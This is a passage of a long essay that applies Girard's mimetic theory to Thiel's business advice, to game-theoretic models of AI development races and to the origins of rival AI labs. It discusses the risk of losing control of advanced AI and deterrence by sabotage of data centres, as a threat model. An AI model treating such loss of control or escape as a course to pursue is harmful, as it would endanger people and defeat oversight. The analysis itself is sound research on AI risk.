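*Zero to One* (2014) grew out of a course on startups that Thiel taught at Stanford in 2012. Blake Masters, a law student in the course, took notes that hundreds of thousands of people read online. In the book, Thiel and Masters distinguish copying what works, which takes the world "from 1 to n", from making something new, which takes it from 0 to 1. The chapters on competition don't mention Girard by name, but Luke Burgis, in *Peter Thiel on René Girard*, finds mimetic theory throughout the book, and Smith notes that Thiel has acknowledged his debt to Girard more openly in interviews.

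Thiel begins by comparing the profits of US airlines and Google in the chapter *All Happy Companies Are Different*. He writes that in 2012 the airlines charged an average fare of $178 and kept 37 cents per passenger trip. Google took in less money but kept 21 per cent of it, and was worth three times as much as all the airlines combined. Airlines sell nearly the same thing, so whenever a route makes money, another airline can enter and push the price down. Thiel concludes that a founder should aim for monopoly, by which he means a company so good at what it does that nobody offers a close substitute.

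Thiel offers two theories of conflict to explain why people compete if competition pays so badly. He attributes to Marx the view that people fight because they are different. He takes the other theory from Shakespeare, whose Montagues and Capulets are alike, grow more alike as they feud, and forget why the feud started. Thiel thinks Shakespeare is the better guide to business. The Shakespearean theory is Girard's account of doubles, and Girard had published a book on Shakespeare in 1991.

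Thiel uses several examples to argue that rivals copy each other's aims until their judgement fails. Microsoft made office software and Google made a search engine, but each moved into the other's markets, until they had competing browsers, search engines, operating systems and tablets. Apple overtook them both, and by January 2013 it was worth $500 billion, while they were worth $467 billion combined. After the startup Square released a square card reader for phones, competitors released readers shaped like a half-moon, a cylinder and a triangle. In the late 1990s several companies competed to sell pet supplies online, and one of them, Pets.com, lost $300 million of its investors' money.

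Thiel claims both that competition removes profit and that competitors lose sight of what is worth winning. Only the second claim depends on Girard's theory. Any introductory economics course teaches the first, and an airline executive with perfect judgement would still have earned 37 cents per passenger. The second is about competitors' minds, and low profits are not evidence for it. Thiel also said in a talk at Stanford Law School that small differences make companies fight harder to stand out. That sounds like Girard, but customers switch easily between similar products, which would make the fight harder even if the owners bore each other no ill will.

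Some of Thiel's examples support his claim about judgement better than others. Microsoft had a good commercial reason to worry about free office software from Google, and Google had one to worry about a browser that could steer people to another search engine. The comparison with Apple depends on its date, since Microsoft overtook Apple again in 2018. The pet companies may have been herding, each taking the others' investment as a sign that the market was good. Thiel's best example is Informix, a small database company that competed with Oracle. Its chief executive put up a billboard showing a broken samurai sword because Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, admired samurai, an insult that was unlikely to sell databases. Informix then collapsed in an accounting scandal, though the billboard did not cause the fraud.

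Ellison is a problem for the theory. Thiel reports that Oracle deliberately collected enemies, on the principle that an enemy should look threatening enough to motivate employees without being a real danger. Someone who chooses a rival because it is useful has kept his judgement. Kilduff found that amateur runners ran faster when a likely rival was in the race, which suggests that rivalry can also improve performance at a fixed task. But Thiel's objection applies to the choice of task, which those runners did not have to make.

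Thiel warns founders against imitation, but he has been happy to invest in other people's imitation. A month after the 2004 symposium, he made the first outside investment in Facebook, of $500,000. He later called the company "doubly mimetic" because it spread by word of mouth and was about word of mouth.

### PayPal and X.com

Thiel and Max Levchin founded Confinity in 1998 and released PayPal, a way to send money by email, in late 1999. Elon Musk's company X.com had offices four blocks away in Palo Alto and a product that matched PayPal feature for feature. According to *Zero to One*, many people at PayPal worked 100 hours a week, aiming to defeat X.com rather than to be productive. One engineer designed a bomb to use against X.com and presented the plan at a team meeting, where his colleagues attributed it to lack of sleep.

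In February 2000 Thiel and Musk began to fear a financial crash more than they feared each other. They met in early March at a café almost exactly halfway between their offices and agreed to merge as equals. Stanford eCorner's *When and Why to Merge With a Competitor to Dominate a Market* (2004), a talk by Levchin and Thiel, gives a more commercial account of the merger. Investors and possible buyers kept treating the two companies as equals, which made it hard for either to raise money. After the merger, Thiel could tell them there was only one company to back. Levchin thought both companies would have run out of cash without the merger, but added that nobody can "run the experiment twice".

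Much of this fight can be explained without Girard's theory. A payment service is more useful the more people have it, so the company that grew fastest could expect to take most of the market. PayPal spent about $20 per customer paying people to join and bring in friends, and it grew from 24 users to a million by mid-April 2000. Even after the merger, it was spending more than $10 million a month. Two level-headed companies might have spent as much, each fearing that the other would take the market first.

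The bomb is harder to explain this way, and so is Thiel's remark that the rivalry was difficult to calm after the merger. By then the two sides shared a financial interest in one company and no longer competed for customers, so a rivalry based only on money should have faded. In September 2000 the board removed Musk as chief executive while he was travelling, and Thiel replaced him. But the executives also disagreed about the brand and the software, and the merger had left them competing for a single top job.

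The way the fight ended counts against the strongest form of Girard's theory. If Thiel and Musk had cared more about their rivalry than about the prize, the threat of losing the prize would not have led them to meet at a café. They stopped fighting within weeks because they feared that loss more than they feared each other.

PayPal isn't a clear example of escaping competition either. Thiel writes that in 2001 it was the only email-based payments company in the world. But most of its growth came from sellers on eBay, which owned a competing payment service called Billpoint. Elsewhere in the book, he warns founders against defining their market this narrowly, giving the example of someone who claims to dominate the market for British food in Palo Alto. Hoffman recalled in Masters of Scale that eBay frightened them all, and that Thiel had asked him to find anyone who would pay $600 million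 for the company. They sold it to eBay in 2002 for $1.5 billion, and Thiel still thinks selling was right because PayPal was not escaping eBay.

### Monopoly, innovation and the companies that failed

Truth on the Market's *Peter Thiel on the Virtues of Monopoly* recommended Thiel's case for monopoly to antitrust officials. Hoffman (2014), in *Entrepreneurship And Competition In Peter Thiel's Zero To One*, predicted that it would become conventional wisdom and thought that would be a shame. Mises Wire's *Peter Thiel on Monopoly and Competition* pointed out that by "competition" Thiel means the textbook case of tiny, identical firms. Few real markets look like that, because most companies sell slightly different products from their competitors and earn modest profits. Thiel, however, insists that most businesses are close to either monopoly or perfect competition.

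He also argues that monopoly profits pay for ambitious research, as Joseph Schumpeter had suggested in 1942. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less incentive than a newcomer to invent a replacement for its own product. If a monopolist earns 10 a year from an old product and could earn 15 from a better one that would replace it, it gains only 5 by inventing it, while a newcomer would gain 15. Thiel's own history fits Arrow's argument at least as well as Schumpeter's, since he describes competitors overtaking dominant firms, first Microsoft's software overtaking IBM's hardware and then Apple's phones eroding Microsoft's dominance.

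Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) compared British industries and found that innovation was highest where competition was moderate. They explain this partly by what they call the escape-competition effect, in which closely matched firms innovate to get away from each other. Later work on American companies did not find the same pattern, so the question remains open. But if Aghion and colleagues are right, a close rival can push a company to do something new, whereas Thiel expects the company to copy the rival.

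The psychologist Adam Grant raised another problem in Knowledge at Wharton's *Peter Thiel's Notes on Startups*. Google was not the first search engine and Facebook was not the first social network, so Thiel's advice seems to imply that nobody should have founded them. Thiel replied that each was new in one important way, Google in how it ranked pages and Facebook in getting people to use their real identities. That may be true, but almost any successful company looks new in some way once we know it succeeded.

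The book's evidence as a whole has the same problem. Thiel writes that happy companies are all different and that failed ones all failed to escape competition, but he picked the happy ones after they had succeeded. Suppose 1,000 founders try something nobody else is doing, and 10 build enormous companies while the rest fail. Another 1,000 enter existing markets, and 300 build modest businesses. Every enormous company would then be one of a kind, yet a founder would be thirty times as likely to survive by entering an existing market. An investor who can back hundreds of startups might still prefer the first group. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would classify companies when they start by how closely they resemble their competitors, then track the failures as well as the successes. Thiel admits in the preface that the book contains no formula for success.

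### What the advice implies for AI

A developer who took Thiel's advice could merge with a rival, build something different, or leave the race. Merging has the clearest effect. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the two developers' combined score is 6 if both are careful, 4 if one hurries, and 2 if both hurry. A single owner of both would therefore be careful, at least if no third developer were in the race. But antitrust law might forbid the merger, and the merged company would hold a great deal of power. PayPal's case suggests that rivals merge when they both fear something else more than they fear each other.

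Building something different helps a company avoid competition when the products are separate. It would help less in a contest to build AI that can do almost any task, because developers who began with different products would be working toward the same one. Leaving a bad contest protects the person who leaves, as it did when Thiel gave up law, but it doesn't make the remaining developers more careful.

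Thiel's advice could also make a race worse. He says PayPal had to compete intensely to escape competition, by growing so fast that nobody would try to catch up. This may work for a company if no other is trying it, but if several developers all believe that the first to pull ahead will have no competitors, each has more reason to hurry. *Zero to One* also advises anyone who has to fight to "strike hard and end it quickly", which is alarming advice for a race that is dangerous because the developers are hurrying.

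Thiel did not apply this argument to AI in 2014. He wrote that computers are tools, not rivals, because they don't want the things people want, and that replacement by computers was "a worry for the 22nd century". That date already looks far too late. The companies building the machines can also be rivals even if the machines want nothing.

Thiel's spending suggests he took the subject more seriously than this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, works on the dangers of very capable AI. MIRI announced that Thiel would match every donation until 15 January 2014 and give three dollars for each dollar from new large donors. DeepMind's founders had approached him at the institute's conference in 2010, as the journalist Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021), and he became one of the company's first investors. Google bought DeepMind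 in January 2014. OpenAI's founding announcement on 11 December 2015 listed Thiel among backers who had together committed $1 billion, but didn't give his share.

DeepMind suited Thiel's doctrine well, because hardly any other company was trying to build general AI in 2010. By the time OpenAI started, DeepMind was already working in the field, so OpenAI was a much poorer fit. But OpenAI began as a non-profit, so Thiel's money was a donation and he could not have expected monopoly profits from it.

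## Mathematical models of races, from the 1930s to 2026

Thiel thinks rivals lose their judgement. In the best-known early mathematical model of a race, countries use no judgement at all. In most later models, including those about AI, competitors calculate perfectly but can still end up in great danger.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist who did important early work on the mathematics of weather. He was also a Quaker, and while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War he began to write the causes of war as equations. He developed them in the 1930s, but they reached a wide audience only in 1960, when his book *Arms and Insecurity* appeared in print. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form, where x and y are the arms of two hostile countries:

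dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms are growing. In the first equation, ky is the country's reaction to its rival's arms. The term ax, which Richardson called fatigue, is how much the cost of the country's own arms slows that growth, and g is a grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The second equation describes the rival in the same way.

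Suppose the countries are alike, with a and g both equal to 1. Each country then adjusts its arms towards 1 plus k times whatever the other has. If k is 0.5, both settle at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If k is 0.9, both settle at 10. If k is 1.1, they never settle. A country whose rival has 10 wants 12, the rival then wants 14.2, and so on without limit. The grievance is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from how strongly each country reacts to the other.

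Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Each government reacts to the arms its rival has now, without considering how the rival will respond to the next increase. With k at 0.9, both countries pay for 10 units of arms and neither gets ahead. A government that foresaw this might propose a limit. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) explained that he left the countries' names out of the equations because he supposed the motives to be common to mankind. He also suspected that much of what people blame on aggression (g) comes from defensiveness (k).

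The reaction term looks like the reciprocal action that Girard took from Clausewitz, but its coefficient k could be the same whether fear or imitation caused the reaction.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. If both alliances react alike, adding the equations together predicts that the yearly growth of their combined spending rises in a straight line with that spending. The figures for the years before the war were regular enough for Richardson to say that foreign politics then had "a rather machine-like quality" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point*, 2016). The line reached zero growth at £194 million, which he took to be the amount of spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset. They spent £199 million in 1909, so on this reading a cut of slightly more than £5 million would have turned the arms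 race into gradual disarmament. Seven years of figures can't support so fine a margin, but when k is large, the equations do imply that a small difference at the start can decide whether a race happens.

Later evidence for the model is weak. Ron Smith points out that two military budgets can grow exponentially for reasons inside each country, such as the influence of arms manufacturers, with neither country reacting to the other. Results also change with the measure of arms, the period and the delay that researchers choose. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern ended at about the time both became nuclear powers. Anyone who tried to infer a reaction between two AI companies from the growth of their budgets would face the same problems.

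### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the standard model of an AI race. The model replaces Richardson's unthinking governments with perfectly rational teams.

Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

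A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. A team could have high enmity without hating its rivals, for example if it expected the winner to take its whole market.

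Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader would like to be completely safe, but if it takes too many precautions, the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer. To do so, the runner-up has to make up the whole of the leader's lead in capability, so its own safety must be lower than the leader's by slightly more than the lead. If it overtakes, its payoff is therefore almost

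leader's safety − lead

because that is the chance that its AI will work. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with a probability equal to the leader's safety, and the runner-up then gets 1 minus enmity. Its payoff is

leader's safety × (1 − enmity)

The runner-up has no reason to undercut as long as overtaking pays no more than staying behind. Setting the two payoffs against each other and simplifying gives the condition

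leader's safety ≤ lead ÷ enmity

The leader chooses the highest safety that satisfies this, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Runner-up's payoff from overtaking | Runner-up's payoff from staying behind | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

The runner-up never wins in any of these cases, but the leader still cuts its precautions because it could lose. At enmity 1, the result is an 80 per cent chance of disaster, even though everyone has reasoned correctly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, which is what high enmity means here.

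Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes only a quarter of the risk, but lowering it further to 0.2 removes the rest. Modest reconciliation between bitter rivals might therefore achieve little, at least when the race is close.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Girard's theory suggests that a few rivalries reach that point. The model takes the level of enmity as an input, so finding out whether any developer is close to that point would require studying the people involved.

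### What the competitors know

In the example, all the teams know how capable everyone is. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. The last case is plausible. In 2013 a research group could count its staff and computers but had little idea how hard general AI would be to build, so it couldn't tell how close it was.

The results depend on how widely capability varies. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. If the maximum is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. If the maximum is near 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

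A team that knows nothing about capabilities weighs a small cut in safety against a small increase in its chance of winning. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety, which is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is. When capabilities are public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters.

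The formulas give these risks for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. The paper's abstract goes further and states that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The top row fits that claim, but the bottom row doesn't, and Armstrong and colleagues write in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when enmity and the importance of skill are both low. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks if it is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks if its rival is close behind. Which of these happens more often depends on the model's parameter values.

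Adding teams usually increases the risk. With enmity at 1 and maximum capability at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42 to 67 per cent if every team's capability is public. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With a maximum capability of 10, the same increase in teams lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, as PayPal and X.com did, though for other reasons. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, showing that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more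 developers shifts those resources towards speed.

The finding about information rests on two assumptions that Emery, Park and Trager (2022) consider extreme in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The original model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, so two teams that learn they are nearly equal have a strong incentive to cut precautions. If luck also affects who wins, a small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning by less. Public information then tends to make the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' AI can be dangerous too, the overall risk rises, because losers tend to be the weaker teams that took fewer precautions, and each team has some incentive to rely on the others'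 precautions.

This correction is substantial because the original result seemed to favour secrecy. Emery and colleagues agree with the original result on enmity, finding that more of it makes the race more dangerous, whatever the teams know.

### Companies, copying and stragglers

Drug makers, like AI companies, gain by being first, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. AI companies faced much weaker pressure of this kind, so they had more to gain from hurrying.

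Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help competitors cooperate on safety: they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose a lot if nobody is, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by hurrying alone. Changing the payoffs can reduce how much trust developers need without making trust unnecessary. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, hurrying alone scored 4. If it scored only 2.5, a developer would do better to be careful if its rival was careful (3 against 2.5), but would still do better to hurry if its rival hurried (1 against 0). Being careful would then be worthwhile for any developer that thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If being careful alone also scored 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to one half.

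Askell and colleagues assume that companies are interested only in profit, to see how bad things could get. They don't believe this assumption, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A developer that is sure its rivals care only about winning has no reason to be careful, even if it would have preferred to be. A race model can therefore do some harm if readers take its assumptions as facts about their competitors.

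They also doubt that an AI race needs a finish line. Companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as they do in other technologies, and still have the same incentive to hurry when the gap between them is small.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, dropped the assumption of perfect calculation. They modelled a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those who do better. This imitation isn't mimetic desire, because all the developers want the prize from the start and copy only ways of getting it.

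In this model, unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but risk a setback in which they lose everything. Suppose they work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large and close. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, so the developers as a group are better off as long as the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent (1.5 × 0.67 is about 1). But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one and half when it meets another unsafe one. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, it averages three-quarters of a prize, 1.5 times as often, while a safe developer averages a quarter. Unsafe development therefore spreads as long as the risk of a setback is below 78 per cent.

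When the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would all be better off safe, but they copy one another's unsafe behaviour, and regulation would help them. Han and colleagues conclude that below 33 per cent, compulsory precautions would do harm by delaying the benefits. But they measure welfare by the average gain to the developers, so the case against regulation would weaken if setbacks also harmed bystanders.

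In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a similar race in pairs. Each round, players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves increased a player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that those who disliked risk would play more safely than those who didn't.

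Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that the odds of a player making an unsafe move nearly doubled after their opponent had made one. The evidence for the effect named in the paper's title is weaker, since the link between being ahead and playing safely was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Because they found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on these patterns. The copying looks like the beginning of a Girardian rivalry, but a player may also answer an unsafe move just to keep a chance at the prize.

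Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled how falling behind affects rational competitors. Two states are learning about a risky technology, and each can use it now or wait until it understands the technology better. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the trailing state is not far behind, it gambles, because using the technology too early is its only way to win. In that case, catching up can make it more careful. A close race may therefore be safer than one in which a hostile state is behind but could still win. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a smaller lead always means more danger.

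Stafford and colleagues also show that safety research can increase the total risk. If a powerful version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that had been using a weaker version may switch to the powerful one. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk. Enmity, by contrast, increases the risk in their model whenever it has any effect.

### A danger that everyone shares

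People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, argue that it would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant this for the sake of argument and draw from it three objections to a race between states. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the project nearing success would have reason to attack its data centres, even at some risk of war. An AI that could defeat a great power would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. And the few people in command of the AI would hold a kind of power over their fellow citizens that no democracy has had to contain.

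They conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. The states need a way to check that nobody is cheating. The argument works against anyone who holds all the assumptions at once. But a government that believed in the military advantage could still consistently want to race if it thought its engineers could keep control and its spies could keep the project secret until it was too late for rivals to respond.

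In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power threatens to sabotage any attempt by another to build a dominant AI. The sabotage would begin with covert operations and could go as far as strikes on data centres. With the prisoner's dilemma scores, a one in four chance of losing everything to sabotage would lower the value of hurrying alone from 4 to 3, no better than being careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but warns that it risks military escalation, and that developers may learn to protect themselves against cyberattacks and other sabotage. That would leave missiles as the only threat and make the standoff much less stable.

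Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not stop a race by itself, while Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a large enough danger could. A small example shows why they disagree.

Suppose two equally capable states can race or pause, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0. If one races and the other pauses, the one that races wins. If both do the same, each has an even chance. An AI built in a race has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and an AI built during a pause has none. The catastrophe costs both states the same amount, whoever causes it. Each state's expected payoff is then:

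| Cost of the catastrophe | Your choice | If the other state pauses | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| 1 | Race | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3 | Race | 0.40 | −0.03 |

If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, racing is better whatever the other state does. If it is three times as bad, pausing is better when the other state pauses. But if the other state races, racing is still better by about 0.43, as before. The catastrophe is then equally likely whether the first state races or pauses, so it lowers both payoffs equally.

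Tan studies a race that is already under way and assumes that the rival will go ahead. The size of the catastrophe then does not affect anyone's decision, and competitors deploy AI even when they expect a net loss, as both states do in the bottom row. Tan calls these cases the suicide region, and infers that smaller disasters along the way would not slow the race either, since they do not change the advantage of winning. Tan proposes making developers pay for unsafe deployment, or sharing the prize. Dumouchel's account of scarcity also led to sharing as a remedy. In the example, if the winner had to give half its gains to the loser, neither state would gain anything by coming first.

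Roussel and colleagues consider states that are still choosing whether to race, and identify four situations. If states fear catastrophe too little, both race. If they fear it more, either both racing or both pausing can be stable, as in the lower half of the table, and the outcome depends on trust. If they fear it a great deal, both pause, and each would do so even if the other raced. This last result holds only if a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning, because otherwise its own care would not reduce the danger. In the fourth situation, a leader pauses from a position of strength, and a weaker rival takes the opportunity to race.

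The two papers are therefore compatible. Fear of catastrophe gives a competitor reason to hold back only if its restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. Restraint would help if the rival would hold back too, or might lose to a more careful leader, but not if the rival will build the same AI regardless.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, expert surveys and opinion polls. This evidence is indirect, because their model depends on how much governments themselves fear losing control compared with how much they fear losing the race.

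### Racing or pacing

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives the most complete account so far of when competitors might slow down voluntarily. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI from moment to moment, while safety research advances steadily at its own, slower speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and the risk can grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety research. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

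The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both keep pace with safety research. If disaster threatens at a rate below the difference, 0.5, they race. A firm that slows down alone gives up 1, because it loses half of its own progress while its rival continues at full speed. A leader will therefore slow down alone only if disaster threatens at a rate above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms race if each expects the other to race, but both can hold back indefinitely if each expects the other to respond to restraint.

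In the middle range, the firms prefer the slower outcome but can still get stuck in the faster one. A single firm can't escape by slowing down first, because if its rival doesn't follow, it gains a short period of safety but loses the lead. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make restraint easier, but Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety research wouldn't rule out a race.

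Their formulas imply that firms that do each other more harm have more to gain from a truce, because more of what they win by racing comes at each other's expense. If the rival's progress lowered profits at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1, the firms would gain only 0.25 from racing together. At a constant level of danger, they could then agree to slow down at half the risk needed before, though the threshold at which a leader slows down alone wouldn't change. In the Armstrong model, firms that do each other more harm also run greater risks.

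The models' results on secrecy also seem to conflict, because they address different questions. Armstrong and colleagues asked what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice about safety. Knowing that a competitor is close may tempt a team to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh asked whether firms can keep to a slower pace over time when each has AI that it hasn't yet released. A firm can build up a much longer lead by cheating if its rival can't see its progress for a year than if the rival would notice within a month. In the middle range of danger, restraint therefore lasts only if each firm can see the other's progress soon enough.

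Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, so disaster matters to these firms only because it would end their income. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms with any concern for the rest of society would find restraint easier.

### Whether speed helps the racer

All this work is about when hurrying benefits those in a race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) adds that people's hurrying doesn't show that it benefits them. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, imagines a group of chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make it a chess tournament, and anyone who came to win has chosen the wrong game. Similarly, many people are building AI as fast as they can, but this may be a mistake even if they care only about themselves.

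She compares them to cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates for fear that an enemy will get its horse inside first and grow rich from the contents. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If they hold soldiers, a city has no reason to pull harder just because its neighbour is pulling hard.

In the prisoner's dilemma, hurrying at least benefits the player who does it, but a city that brings in a wooden horse full of soldiers is worse off for having succeeded. The distinction matters, she argues, because people use the supposed race to excuse imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading competitors to slow down. Both excuses hold only if speed is in the competitors' interest, and the fact that they are going fast doesn't establish that.

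Grace doesn't try to show that the horses are full of soldiers, so a developer confident of controlling its AI could accept her distinction and carry on. Soldiers from a neighbour's horse might also attack every city, in which case a city that leaves its own horse outside is no safer, as in Tan's situation. But her argument does show that a race between developers doesn't prove that the incentives favour racing, though people often cite it as proof.

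If the incentives don't favour racing, something else must explain why developers race. They could be wrong about the danger, or each could be treating the others' effort as evidence that advanced AI is valuable, as in herding. They could also want it because their rivals do, as in mimetic desire. Game theory can describe what competitors should do given what they want and believe, but it can't show which of these explanations is correct.

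### The prize, the enmity and the competitors

The models described here differ over information, trust and the size of the danger, but they take the same three things as given.

These models fix the value of the prize in advance. Armstrong and colleagues give a working AI a value of 1, and Fudenberg and Koh fix how much each improvement adds to profits. A competitor may change its speed when it learns that its rival is ahead, but the rival's effort to build AI never makes the competitor value AI more.

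The models also fix the enmity, or an equivalent such as the harm that a rival's progress does to profits. In them, a team resents its next defeat exactly as much as its first, even if a competitor has repeatedly beaten it, insulted it or copied it. Even in Richardson's equations, where each side continually arms in response to the other, the strength of the response stays constant. A modeller could let enmity or the prize depend on what the rival does, but a model in which everything can change predicts very little, and these models were built to answer other questions.

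Finally, these models fix the set of competitors. The two firms, two states or some number of teams all already want the AI when the model begins. Han and colleagues let developers copy one another's strategies, but every developer is already racing, so none joins the race after seeing another do so.

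## How the AI laboratories became rivals, 2010 to 2026

Most of the leading AI laboratories exist because somebody objected to an earlier one, a history that race models leave out by starting with the competitors already in place. The founders of OpenAI were afraid of Google, the founders of Anthropic had stopped trusting OpenAI, and Elon Musk started xAI after falling out with his OpenAI co-founders. A reader of Girard would see people learning from their rivals what to want. The founders mostly said they were trying to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. Lawsuits have made many of their private messages public, and these are better evidence than press releases because they were not written for the public.

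### DeepMind and the email about Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Legg had already written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. They had hardly any competitors, so rivalry does not explain why they wanted to build it. They may have taken the desire from what a Girardian would call distant mediators, such as Alan Turing or science fiction writers, but they were not competing with those people to build it.

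Musk invested in DeepMind, as Thiel had, partly to keep an eye on it. When Google set out to buy the company, Musk tried to arrange a competing purchase, as Walter Isaacson recounts in *Elon Musk* (2023). Google bought DeepMind, and Musk worried that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take the danger of AI seriously.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about AI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project for AI that would support regulation, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. They announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

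In Stendhal's novel, the mayor hires a tutor because Valenod might hire him first, and Altman gives a similar reason for building AI. But Valenod had shown no interest in the tutor, while Google already owned the most ambitious laboratory in the field. Even someone without envy could have feared leaving so much power to one company. That fear better explains why the founders wanted a second laboratory than why they wanted theirs to be first.

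Altman has also given a motive that doesn't mention Google. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said he started OpenAI because he already believed that building general AI, and making it good for the world, would be among the most exciting and important things anyone could do. On this account, he didn't copy his desire to build AI from anyone else. But he was recalling his motives about ten years later, and Girard would expect someone who had copied the desire to remember it the same way.

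### The fight for control and the charter

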